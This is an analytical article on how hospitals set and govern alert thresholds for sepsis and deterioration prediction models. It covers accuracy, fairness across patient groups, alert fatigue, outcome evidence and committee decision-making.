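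*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same problem, in which a model that works well appears to overestimate risk. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulates it using a published model's results. The researchers assumed that clinicians treated some of the flagged patients who had originally gone untreated, and that the treatment sometimes worked. The more often treatment worked, the further the measured AUROC fell, even though the model's predictions did not change.

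A model can also look accurate because people act on its predictions. If doctors stop treating patients who are predicted to die, more of those patients will die and the predictions will seem correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can do harm in this way and still rank patients well after launch, and that a fall in measured performance may mean the model is helping patients.

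Clinicians' responses to sepsis alerts can make the alerts' positive predictive value (PPV) look lower or higher than it is. Early treatment can prevent the organ failure that would have confirmed an alert, while the cultures and antibiotics that an alert prompts can make a doubtful one look correct. If PPV changes after launch, a hospital can't tell from that figure alone whether the threshold has become too low or too high.

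The cleanest solution is to run the model silently first, recording its scores without showing them to clinicians, as both Boston studies did. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both versions of Epic's model this way at their four sites, but the hospitals already relied on the alerts for patient care.

### The same threshold for young and old

A threshold can also work very differently for two groups of patients in the same hospital. Tuttle and colleagues found that, at a threshold of 25, the model in Boston caught 35% of sepsis cases in patients under 34 and 67% in patients over 69. It raised false alarms for less than 1% of the younger patients without sepsis, compared with 32% of the older ones.

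The model was better at ranking risk among young people than in the older group, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.75, although the gap between the groups might suggest that it works badly for them. Even a perfectly calibrated score can produce such a gap when risk is distributed differently within each group. In the following invented example, every patient has a risk of either 2% or 20%, and the hospital sends an alert at 10% or above.

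| | 1,000 older patients | 1,000 younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 2% risk | 600 | 950 |
| Patients with a 20% risk | 400 | 50 |
| Sepsis cases | 92 | 29 |
| Cases flagged | 80 | 10 |
| Cases missed | 12 | 19 |
| False alarms | 320 | 40 |
| Sensitivity | 87% | 34% |
| Share of non-cases flagged | 35% | 4% |
| PPV | 20% | 20% |

The threshold implies the same trade-off for younger and older patients, nine false alarms for one more true alert, and an alert is equally reliable at any age. But most of the young people who develop sepsis had a risk of only 2%, so the system misses two-thirds of them. Older patients without sepsis are about nine times as likely as younger ones to get an unnecessary check.

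The hospital could find more cases among young patients by giving them a lower threshold. In this example, it would send alerts for those with a 2% risk, which adds 49 false alarms for each extra case found. A 25-year-old with a 2% risk would then get a check, while a 75-year-old with a 5% risk would not.

Disagreements about group-specific thresholds are often about what equal treatment requires. Some people think patients with the same risk should get the same response. Others think patients who have sepsis should have the same chance of detection, whichever group they belong to. When groups differ as they do in the table, a single threshold can satisfy both views only by flagging everybody or nobody.

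The case for separate thresholds is strongest when the score is miscalibrated for one group. If it underestimates risk in women, for example, a lower cut-off for women means that women and men are flagged at the same true risk. Separate thresholds also make sense when a miss or a false alarm does more harm in one group, which may well be true of age groups. It's much harder to argue that a missed case matters more in one racial group than in another, and a hospital that set separate thresholds on that basis would be giving patients with equal risks different care because of their race.

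There are often too few cases to set such thresholds reliably. In the Boston data, sensitivity was 60% for Black patients and 63% for white patients, but the figure for Black patients is based on only 77 cases, so the gap could easily be chance. The gap in false alarms was larger, with the model flagging 6% of Black patients without sepsis and 15% of white ones, although differences in age may explain some of that. If clinicians often overlook sepsis in a group, the model's miss rate for that group looks lower than it is, because untreated patients don't count as cases.

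A hospital could instead lower the threshold for everyone until the worst-served group does well enough, much as the urinary infection study did. This treats patients at equal risk the same way, but it can flag many more people. In the invented example, the only lower threshold that helps the young patients flags all 2,000 people.

Wong and colleagues audited the model for fairness in their 2026 validation. Sepsis was more common in older, male, white and non-Hispanic patients, and the model's performance closely followed the rate of sepsis in each group. Beyond that, they found no major sign that the model worked better or worse because of age, sex, race or ethnicity.

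That is mildly reassuring about how the model ranks patients. But the audit compared sepsis rates, typical scores and AUROCs, and none of these shows the share of cases that a threshold misses. In Boston, the AUROC was almost the same for patients under 34 and those aged 34 to 69 (0.87 and 0.86), yet the threshold of 25 caught 35% of cases in the younger group and 59% in the older group. To know whom its alerts miss, a hospital has to count misses and false alarms for each group at the threshold it uses.

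### What local testing can settle

A hospital can use its own records to measure how well the model ranks its patients, how many cases each threshold would catch, how many false alarms it would raise, and whether these numbers change over time. If the ranking is poor, the hospital can retrain the model. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters for this, which a small hospital may take years to collect. Retraining can also change which patients get a given score, so a hospital that keeps its old threshold may change its trade-off between missed cases and false alarms without noticing.

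Even when a model works well at every hospital, someone has to choose which measure of performance to keep equal across them. Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested a model from Duke University in North Carolina at four emergency departments in Ohio (*Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*). It ranked patients very well at all four, with AUROCs from 0.91 to 0.96. When they set each department's threshold to give a PPV of 20%, sensitivity ranged from 27% to 76%. When they aimed for a sensitivity of 60% instead, the PPV ranged from 16% to 24%. The department with 27% sensitivity had the highest AUROC, and its sensitivity was probably low because sepsis was rarer there.

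With an equal PPV, every department gets four false alarms for each true alert, which sounds fair to staff. But the published figures imply that the department with 27% sensitivity could have reached 60% with roughly six false alarms per extra case. Under the same rule, the largest department went from 60% to 76% with about seven per extra case. The rule therefore left cases undetected in the first department that would have taken fewer false alarms to find than the extra cases detected in the largest.

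Using the same risk threshold on a calibrated score would avoid this, but sensitivity and PPV would then differ between departments. It would also assume that a false alarm is equally burdensome everywhere, which is doubtful if one department has a spare nurse and another doesn't. Patel and colleagues want each hospital to choose its threshold by net benefit for the particular use. Valan and colleagues suggest that managers adjust it to the number of alerts their staff can handle, after a silent trial in which clinicians review the flagged patients. The two methods can lead to different thresholds from the same local data, and a hospital could not decide between them by doing more validation.

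## What alerts do once they are sent

Testing a threshold on past records shows which patients it would flag, but not how many of them the alerts would help. A live alert helps a patient only if somebody reads it, believes it and does something they wouldn't have done anyway. If staff respond less as alerts multiply, a hospital that lowers its threshold may flag more patients with sepsis but treat fewer of them.

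### Overload and desensitisation

Alert fatigue could arise from overload, when clinicians get more alerts than they have time to sort through and miss the useful ones. It could also arise from desensitisation, when clinicians get so used to an alert that they respond to it less, even if it is rare. Raising the threshold should relieve overload quickly but would do much less about desensitisation. If desensitisation is the cause, a short pilot would overestimate how well staff will respond later.

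Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Between 2010 and mid-2013, the clinicians received 1.27 million reminders on matters such as vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. For each extra reminder they received per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one of them. They were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for every 5-percentage-point rise in the share that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to acceptance.

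A 30% fall in the acceptance rate is large enough to cancel out the extra reminder. The typical clinician got 3.2 reminders per visit and accepted about a fifth of them, or 0.64 per visit. With 4.2 reminders and a 30% lower acceptance rate, the clinician would accept 0.59 per visit. But the confidence interval for the fall runs from 18% to 40%, and after an 18% fall the clinician would accept slightly more than before (0.69).

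These figures compare clinicians with one another, and those who got more reminders may have had more complicated patients. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for patients' illnesses, but probably not completely. Clinicians who got more drug warnings per visit accepted a larger share of reminders, the opposite of what overload would cause. They suspect this is due to an unmeasured difference between patients, such as the number of drugs they take.

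Ancker and colleagues found no sign of desensitisation to six newly launched reminders, though six is a small sample. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because patients who came late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which doctors' response rate to alerts about a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

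A larger study from Seoul also found that doctors heeded a smaller share of alerts over time. Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, followed 993 hospital doctors through 2.7 million drug alerts over 18 months. The doctors overrode 62% of the alerts, and the rate began to climb after the twelfth month. On average, a doctor's override rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first 12. This looks like desensitisation, but overload could also explain it, because the rate of alerts rose after a year and overrides increased most among doctors who received the most alerts. Whatever the cause, a hospital that tests an alert for three months could miss such a decline.

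### When staff are right to ignore an alert

The clinicians in New York accepted fewer than 1% of drug warnings. Such a high override rate can mean that staff have alert fatigue, or that the alerts are poor and staff are sensible to override them.

Ancker and colleagues cite a review of override rates that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. They also cite a later study that found no relationship. These findings are weaker evidence against alert fatigue than they seem, because different hospitals send different kinds of alert, and when doctors already override more than nine in ten alerts, the rate cannot rise much.

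Some evidence for alert fatigue is also weaker than it seems. At one children's hospital, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. If the hospital had retired half of its alerts, and pharmacists had always overridden those, the rate would have fallen by the same amount without any pharmacist behaving differently.

*Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 69 articles and found override rates for drug allergy alerts of up to about 90%. Doctors often explained that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble, or that the benefit outweighed the risk. Only one article specifically measured what happened to patients, and it found that overriding allergy alerts did not often lead to harm.

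Judging whether an override was justified requires reading the patient's records. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) did this in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* for 382 drug alerts from an emergency department in Seoul, all of types that doctors frequently overrode. The reviewers considered only 28 of the alerts (7%) relevant to the patient. Doctors overrode 355 of the 382 alerts, and the reviewers judged 340 of those overrides justified.

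The other 15 overrides were of relevant alerts, however, so doctors ignored more than half of the 28 warnings that deserved a response. Park and colleagues report that 92% of the doctors' responses were appropriate, which is true but mostly reflects how many useless alerts there were to dismiss. (The reviewers often disagreed before they settled on a joint verdict, so these numbers are rough.)

Computer logs can also make staff look more responsive than they are. The log counted 182 alerts in the sample as accepted, but in at least 155 of these cases doctors prescribed the same drug to the same patient within 48 hours.

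Nearly all of this evidence concerns fixed rules about drugs and routine care. A sepsis alert is more urgent, and staff may treat it differently. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, writes that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. But the study cited for this figure compares other early-warning scores, so the figure is hard to rely on.

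### The thousand patients again

Alert fatigue can reverse the choice between the invented hospital's two thresholds. The strict threshold raised 150 false alarms and the loose one raised 380. Suppose staff act on 80% of alerts at the strict threshold and 50% at the loose one. The last column uses other invented rates, for staff who can partly tell true alerts from false ones.

| | Strict: staff act on 80% | Loose: staff act on 50% | Loose: staff act on 70% of true alerts and 40% of false ones |
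|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis patients flagged | 30 | 42 | 42 |
| Sepsis patients reached | 24 | 21 | 29 |
| Needless checks | 120 | 190 | 152 |
| Share of all alerts acted on | 80% | 50% | 43% |

If the response rate at the loose threshold falls to 50% for all alerts, staff make 67 more checks than at the strict threshold and reach three fewer patients with sepsis. They reach six of the 12 extra patients it flags, but only 15, rather than 24, of the 30 patients the strict threshold would also flag. The loose threshold is then worse on both counts, so no exchange rate between misses and false alarms can justify it.

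The loose threshold reaches more patients than the strict one only if staff act on more than 57% of its alerts. If they act on 60%, it reaches about one more patient and leads to 108 extra needless checks. If they act on 80%, which assumes no fatigue, it leads to about 19 needless checks for each extra patient reached. A test on past records would also give this figure, so a hospital that relies on such a test could badly underestimate the number of needless checks per extra patient.

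In the last column, however, staff act on only 43% of alerts, the lowest share in the table, but reach the most patients. Compared with the strict threshold, they make about six extra needless checks for each extra patient reached. The doctors in Seoul were even more selective, acting on 13 of the 28 relevant alerts but only eight of the 354 irrelevant ones. A manager who judged a threshold by its override rate alone would reject the best option in the table. The share of true alerts that staff act on is more useful, but a hospital can measure it only by checking afterwards which flagged patients had sepsis.

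### Do patients survive more often?

A prompt response matters only if it helps the patient, and few studies have examined whether it does. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, covers 11 studies of machine-learning alerts in emergency care. Only three of them measured treatment or outcomes as well as accuracy.

The best known of the three studies examined TREWS, a Johns Hopkins University system used by about 2,000 clinicians at five hospitals. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among those whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours. The relative reduction was 18.7%, which led to the Scientific American headline *Algorithm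 That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent*.

The headline is stronger than the evidence. Every patient in that comparison had an alert, so the study compared fast responses with slow or absent ones and can't show how patients would have fared without TREWS. Patients who wait may also differ in other ways. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the example of an overwhelmed care team, which might leave an alert unanswered for hours and also give worse care for unrelated reasons. The researchers describe the result as an association. Suchi Saria, whose group developed TREWS, also founded the company that sells it, and the claim that it cut false alerts tenfold comes from a company press release.

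Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared patients with and without an alert at the University of California San Diego in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*. Their model, COMPOSER, was introduced in two emergency departments in December 2022. Over the next five months, 9.5% of the 1,152 patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with an expected 11.4%. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) is equivalent to 22 fewer deaths.

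The expected figure is a statistical forecast. Actual mortality was 10.3% in the 23 months before the launch, so more than half of the benefit depends on the forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen. A rise was plausible because the five months included the winter, when patients with sepsis tend to do worse. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

It's also unclear how the alerts could have saved so many people. The share of patients who got antibiotics on time was 1.8 percentage points higher than forecast, and mortality fell by about as much. If that increase alone explained the fall, almost every extra patient treated on time would otherwise have died. More patients also got enough fluids, and some may have received antibiotics sooner within the time limit. Boussina and colleagues suggest that the launch may have made staff more alert to sepsis in general,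 an effect that could fade. They did not measure the other side of the trade-off, which is harm to patients without sepsis, such as needless antibiotics.

The team set the threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases, which had given a PPV of 20% in earlier tests. Both figures can't have held for the live alerts, because there were about 235 alerts a month and nearly as many patients with sepsis. If only a fifth of the alerts were true, they reached only about a fifth of those patients. Reaching 80% of the patients would have required about four in five alerts to be true. The live system left out patients whose sepsis treatment had already started, and it showed the alert only when a nurse opened the patient's record. Rules like these can change the balance of misses and false alarms as much as the threshold does.

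Randomised trials avoid most of these problems. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2024) tested a sepsis alert on about 60,000 patients at five Saudi hospitals, where wards switched it on in a random order. After adjustment, patients were about 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days when the alert was on. The alert used a simple rule rather than a machine-learning model.

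Two other trials leave the effect on deaths less clear. In one, at a single centre in Thailand, 68% of patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under usual care, according to the 2025 review. The review reports better patient outcomes only for the other two studies. Faster antibiotics may have helped the Thai patients, but the evidence that an hour makes much difference is weak.

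MetroHealth in Cleveland ran a small randomised trial of Epic's sepsis score. Boussina and colleagues report that patients whose care included the score spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following 28 days. Patients would care about this result, and random assignment makes it more convincing than a before-and-after comparison. But the measure combines survival with length of stay, so it can improve without any fall in deaths, and nobody has yet shown the same benefit across other hospitals.

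In north-west London, patients flagged by a digital alert were 35% more likely to get intravenous antibiotics within an hour, and their mortality was 14% lower in relative terms, according to *Digital Sepsis Alert*, a summary from the NIHR, Britain's public funder of health research. The study was an evaluation of routine care, so it shares some of the weaknesses of the San Diego study.

### Calling the rapid response team automatically

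Some hospitals send alerts straight to a rapid response team, the critical-care staff who come to the bedside when a patient on an ordinary ward gets worse. RWJBarnabas, a hospital group in New Jersey, does this with the Epic Deterioration Index, which scores patients from 0 to 100 on their risk of serious decline from any cause. A score of about 60 triggers a message to the team's phones.

The group studied 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. After it introduced the system, mortality among them fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the risk-adjusted odds of death were 18% lower, according to RWJBarnabas Health (2026). The share of these patients' hospital stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

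Per 100 high-risk patients, that is about 12 more stays with a team visit and 4.5 fewer deaths, or one death avoided for fewer than three extra visits. Few hospital treatments work that well, so something besides the visits probably contributed. The researchers credit a combination of staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic messages. The makeup of the high-risk group could also have changed. If nurses recorded observations more often once the score was live, some milder cases that would previously have gone unnoticed might have crossed 60, and the group's average mortality would have fallen without any improvement in care. Risk adjustment should remove some of that effect, but perhaps not all.

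Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, takes the results as proof that early visits prevent needless intensive care. The study had no randomised comparison, so it can't prove this. Even with automatic alerts, more than 60% of high-risk stays involved no call to the team, partly because the software sends no message for patients already in intensive care or receiving comfort care.

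In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Stanford researchers better isolated the effect of an alert by comparing patients who scored just above and just below the alert threshold. They used the same Epic score on four general medical wards, where an alert prompted nurses and doctors to assess the patient together. The threshold was 65 and the study included 9,938 patients, according to The Hospitalist. Patients just above and just below 65 are about equally ill, but only those above it trigger an alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes at 65 is probably due to the alert and the response to it. Patients just above the threshold had fewer escalations of care.

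This design is especially useful for choosing a threshold because it measures the benefit for the patients whom a small change would affect. If alerts help people who score 66, they probably also help people who score 64, which is a reason to consider lowering the threshold if staff can handle the extra alerts. The result provides little evidence about whether alerts would help patients who score 40.

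The two hospitals also defined success differently. Stanford counted a call to the rapid response team as one of the escalations the alert was supposed to prevent, while the New Jersey hospital saw more calls as a sign that the alert was working. Either view can make sense, depending on whether the ward staff or the team should act first, but a hospital has to choose one before it judges its threshold by the number of calls.

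Another large randomised trial tested a different kind of score, which a machine-learning model calculates from nurses' notes as they write them. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the researchers assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use the system or not. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the warnings and 0.95% without them, or one death fewer for every 250 admissions. The effect is large, and it would be good to see another trial repeat it. Together, these results and those from the Saudi and Stanford studies are reasonable evidence that a warning with an organised response can help patients, but none of the three studies compared a stricter threshold with a looser one.

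### Remedies, and whose work they add to

Hospitals can reduce fatigue without raising the threshold, usually by giving some of the work to somebody else.

Many alert systems silence repeat alerts. The New York data support this practice, since about a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders were repeats, and clinicians who had overridden a reminder once overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient. At Duke University's hospitals, a page about a deteriorating patient silences further pages about that patient for six hours, according to DIHI, the university's health innovation institute. COMPOSER silences repeat alerts for eight hours if the nurse answers that they suspect no infection, and for 12 hours if the nurse says that treatment is under way or promises to notify a doctor.

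While alerts are silenced, staff have to notice any change themselves. Eight hours can span a shift change, so the nurse on duty when the patient gets worse may not be the one who dismissed the alert. The silence can also cover the hours that matter most, as the Boston simulation of Epic's sepsis model suggested. Hospitals could allow a new alert during this period if the score rises sharply. RWJBarnabas is now studying patients whose scores climb quickly, though alerts for them would increase the total number staff receive.

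Tiered systems reserve the most urgent alert for the highest scores. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* reports that when RWJBarnabas first tested the deterioration score, a committee examined how often alerts fired and for whom, then adjusted the system for "oversensitivity". The committee set green for scores up to about 30, yellow up to 59 and red from 60, with only red sending a message to the rapid response team. It chose to alert the team rather than the bedside nurse or the attending doctor to limit paperwork and avoid delays.

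A system with three tiers has two thresholds, and each needs its own judgement about misses and false alarms. The yellow tier is harder to get right. If yellow requires extra observations, bedside nurses do the work the committee wanted to spare them. If it requires nothing, a patient who scores 59 may get no more attention than one who scores 20.

Passive alerts, such as those from TREWS, leave a note in the record without interrupting clinicians. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that one TREWS hospital had previously used a rule-based pop-up for sepsis. Clinicians eventually evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts, a high rate for any alert, but only 53% within an hour and 73% within three. Such delays could be too long for a patient in septic shock. Passive alerts also rely on clinicians remembering to look, and the busiest are the most likely to forget. They don't prevent fatigue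 either, since the drug alerts in Seoul were also passive and overrides still rose.

A person can also check each alert before it reaches the doctor, as Kaiser's remote nurses do. In the TREWS study, about 27% of the patients whose alerts clinicians evaluated had sepsis by the study's definition, compared with about half of those whose alerts clinicians confirmed. But clinicians did not confirm 29% of the alerts for patients who had sepsis. These figures suggest that a human check works much like a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms and more missed cases, except that the person can use information the model lacks.

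In San Diego, emergency nurses see the alert first and decide whether to tell a doctor. They said they would in more than half of cases, and their responses stayed steady over the five months of the study. Each nurse got only 1.65 alerts a month because the hospital spreads them over roughly 140 nurses. A single team handling the same alerts would receive about eight a day. Spreading the alerts out keeps fatigue low but gives each nurse little practice in judging them. A dedicated team would get plenty of practice, but the hospital would have to fund it.

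The San Diego group has since automated part of the checking. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a version of COMPOSER in which a language model reviews patients whose scores are too uncertain to act on. It considers 19 possible diagnoses, including conditions that resemble sepsis, such as heart failure and a blood clot in the lung. This spares the nurses some false alarms, but somebody still has to decide which scores count as uncertain and what level of model confidence should trigger an alert to a nurse.

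## Who makes the choice in a hospital

Several groups together determine how many false alarms a hospital will accept to find one more case of sepsis. Developers choose what the model predicts, a supplier suggests a threshold, a committee adopts one, and software staff decide how often an alert may repeat. The nurses who answer the alerts have little say in these choices, and patients usually have none.

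### Developers and suppliers

Developers influence the trade-off before anyone discusses a threshold, because they decide what counts as a true alert. The best-documented case is Sepsis Watch, the Duke University model that Valan and colleagues later tested in Ohio. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, 2020) describes how the team aligned its definition of sepsis with a measure called SEP-1. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, uses SEP-1 to check whether hospitals complete the recommended steps of sepsis treatment. CMS therefore helped determine which of the model's alerts would count as correct, although it had never seen the model.

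The time window also affects which alerts count as true. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation says it trained the model to predict sepsis within the next 12 hours because staff could act on such a warning. But *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) includes a fact sheet for version 1.0 that gives a window of four hours. An alert eight hours before sepsis would count as true only under the 12-hour window.

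Few developers have to deal with the results of a missed case or a false alarm. Duke's developers were closer to those results than most, since they worked for the hospital system and kept a screen of live scores in their office. The clinical team also discussed switching the system off if care didn't improve.

A commercial supplier is further from the hospital but reaches far more patients. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025, and that 74% of those had models from their records-system supplier. Epic promised models "tuned to each patient population" in *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), although its first sepsis model used the same formula at every hospital. If a threshold suggested by the supplier works badly, the supplier's reputation may suffer somewhat,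 but the errors directly affect the hospital's staff and patients.

### Four committees

At Saint Louis University Hospital, a sepsis committee could itself adjust the threshold. Aquino (2019) reports that Epic's alert appeared at a score of 6% in the emergency department and 8% on the wards. If those scores are read as probabilities of sepsis, the thresholds imply accepting about 16 false alarms for one more true alert in the emergency department and 11.5 on the wards. Scott Isbell, a laboratory director on the committee, said the model's settings were aimed at "not missing anybody".

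At Michigan, the same model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at a threshold of 6. The Saint Louis committee had Epic's report, which gave a PPV of 16% at a threshold of 4% and 50% at a threshold of 40%, but the committee was still collecting its own results months after the alerts went live. Isbell said it was unclear whether treating the flagged patients could do harm. So the committee had chosen a trade-off without good local figures for missed cases or a clear idea of how bad a false alarm was.

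Partners HealthCare, the Boston system now called Mass General Brigham, wrote rules instead of choosing a cut-off on a score. On a ward, a patient with signs of possible infection generally needs three further abnormal signs, such as fast breathing or confusion, to trigger the lowest level of alert. Two are enough if the patient has a risk factor such as diabetes or cancer. Partners' *PHS Sepsis Best Practice Alert (BPA) Criteria and Logic* says the system's sepsis collaborative relied on published evidence and its members' clinical expertise. It warns staff that the alerts will "certainly flag some patients who do not actually have sepsis", but doesn't estimate how many.

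More than 140 people regularly take part in the sepsis collaborative at Ochsner Health, a Louisiana-based hospital group, but only four people have final authority over changes to the alerts, according to its *Revolutionizing Sepsis Management* (2024). Two are doctors who also hold technology or innovation posts, and two are quality managers. Ochsner used a table of sensitivity and specificity to choose its cut-offs, then excluded patients in intensive care, hospice patients and anyone already on antibiotics.

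Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* sets out a more formal procedure. The committee can have a new model run in the background for six months before deciding whether clinicians should use it. Approval requires a unanimous vote, with at least six of the nine voting departments present. Nursing informatics and ethics each have a vote, but ward nurses have no seat of their own, and the Office of Patient Experience attends only as an occasional guest.

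The Michigan committee checks that a model meets a real need, doesn't introduce bias and has good documentation. Its charter doesn't mention alert thresholds, so members could approve a model without discussing how many false alarms to accept. The unanimity rule also favours leaving things as they are, because one department can block a useful alert and nobody will count the patients the alert would have helped.

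Michigan's ward nurses did influence the alerts in 2020, when their complaints led to the pause that Piatek describes. But complaints are a poor substitute for a vote, because nurses complain after they have dealt with the false alarms, and their complaints don't reveal missed cases.

### Rules for repeat alerts

Software staff can alter the alert burden without changing the threshold. At Partners, once a clinician acknowledges an alert, the system suppresses others of the same or a lower level for 48 hours. The first version of Sepsis Watch had a 12-hour "snooze" that hid a patient from the list. Duke removed it in the second version so every patient stayed visible.

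*Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reports that 54% of 895 automated sepsis alerts over three months in a Michigan children's intensive care unit were repeats. Blocking repeats would have more than halved the number of alerts. The people who write such a rule can see from the logs how many interruptions it prevents, but not which patients got worse while repeat alerts were blocked. Duke sensibly required its governance committee to approve all changes of this kind.

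### The nurses who ran Sepsis Watch

An earlier alert at Duke fired more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of its notifications. For Sepsis Watch, which started in November 2018, the team gave a tablet to a rapid response nurse instead of sending pop-ups to everyone. If a patient's score rose above 60%, the nurse had to phone the emergency physician, the only person who could diagnose sepsis.

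Sendak reports that the team chose thresholds based on their positive predictive value (PPV) and the number of alerts they would produce, and agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. Clinical leaders then reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the threshold. The review would have shown whether the flagged patients deserved a call, but not which patients the threshold missed.

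At the 60% threshold, the positive predictive value was only 20%. With a calibrated score it would have been at least 60%, so the threshold was much less strict than it looked. The score flagged about seven patients as high risk on an average day, and five or six of those were false alarms. Another 14 or so already met the criteria for sepsis, and the nurse had to call about them too. Seven a day is far below four an hour, so even allowing for busy periods, the nurses' capacity probably wasn't the only reason for the threshold.

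The calls were also harder than the plan suggested. Elish and Watkins describe in *Repairing Innovation* how nurses had to work around the medical hierarchy and judge how best to tell doctors about a score. The nurses began reading the patient's chart before phoning so they could answer the doctor's questions, which the designers hadn't planned. But when doctors asked why the software had flagged someone, a leader of the nursing team could only say that "it's based on an algorithm", as she recalls in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*.

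Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" and argue that it often goes unseen and undervalued. If reading a chart and phoning a doctor took 15 minutes per patient (an invented figure), 21 patients a day would take more than five hours of nursing time. Duke's weekly reports tracked the number of patients and whether they got the recommended treatment, but not the time nurses spent on calls or the cases the threshold missed.

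This evidence comes from one hospital and is mostly qualitative. Elish (2018) began with about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation. Sendak and colleagues, several of whom also built the system, draw on 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. The nurses at Duke probably had more influence than most nurses do, since two of them helped to design the tool and their feedback changed whom they phoned and what the screen showed. But Sendak and colleagues don't describe any change to the threshold.

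Even an experienced nurse would have trouble judging a threshold from the bedside. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time. In ten alerts, a nurse would expect two true ones at a PPV of 20% and about one at 12%, a difference too small to notice.

Missed cases and false alarms both harm patients, few of whom know that the alert exists. At Duke, a research ethics board and the treating doctors were responsible for patients' interests. Neither was required to ask patients how they would weigh a missed case against needless antibiotics.

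### How many hospitals test their models

A committee can't make an informed choice without local results. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed answers from 2,425 US hospitals to a 2023 survey and found that about 65% used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025).

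ONC, the federal office for health information technology, reports higher totals for the same year, apparently because it also counts hospitals that tested only a few of their models. Its figures for 2024 are better, mainly because more hospitals tested most or all of their models.

| Hospitals using predictive AI that tested for | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, in most or all models | 63% | 71% |
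| Accuracy, in at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
| Bias, in most or all models | 44% | 57% |
| Bias, in at least a few models | 73% | 74% |

These figures may make hospitals look somewhat better than they are, since about half didn't respond in 2024. At 15% of those that did, the person answering didn't know whether anyone had tested the models for accuracy, although the survey was meant for whoever knew most about the hospital's IT. A hospital can also test accuracy by calculating an AUROC and never look at the trade-off involved in its choice of threshold.

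ONC also asked who was accountable for evaluating the models. Two-thirds of hospitals named a committee or task force for predictive AI, 60% named department leaders and 41% named IT staff. The published answers have no category for bedside nurses or patients.

Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they built their own, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger system. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists the researchers' possible reasons for other hospitals not testing, including cost, lack of expertise and no financial reward. The hospitals that depend most on a supplier's suggested threshold are therefore often the least able to check it.

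### Quality targets, blame and unpaid attention

US hospitals have had to report their SEP-1 results since 2015, and Ochsner says the results began to affect hospitals' payments in 2024. Each Ochsner hospital had to provide the complete recommended treatment in 60% of sampled sepsis cases that year, up from 49% across the group in 2021. Partners says the main purposes of its alerts are awareness of sepsis and compliance with recommended treatment. Duke's planned evaluation had compliance as its main outcome and deaths as a secondary one.

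SEP-1 rewards a hospital for treating sepsis promptly and completely but doesn't penalise it for interrupting nurses or giving antibiotics to patients without sepsis. A manager who looks only at this measure therefore has a reason to prefer a low threshold. But more alerts may do little to improve compliance. Duke's clinicians thought most failures happened because staff didn't follow up, not because they failed to detect sepsis, so Duke built a tool to track each step of treatment. Duke still considered PPV when choosing its alert threshold, and its evaluation plan included checks for overtreatment.

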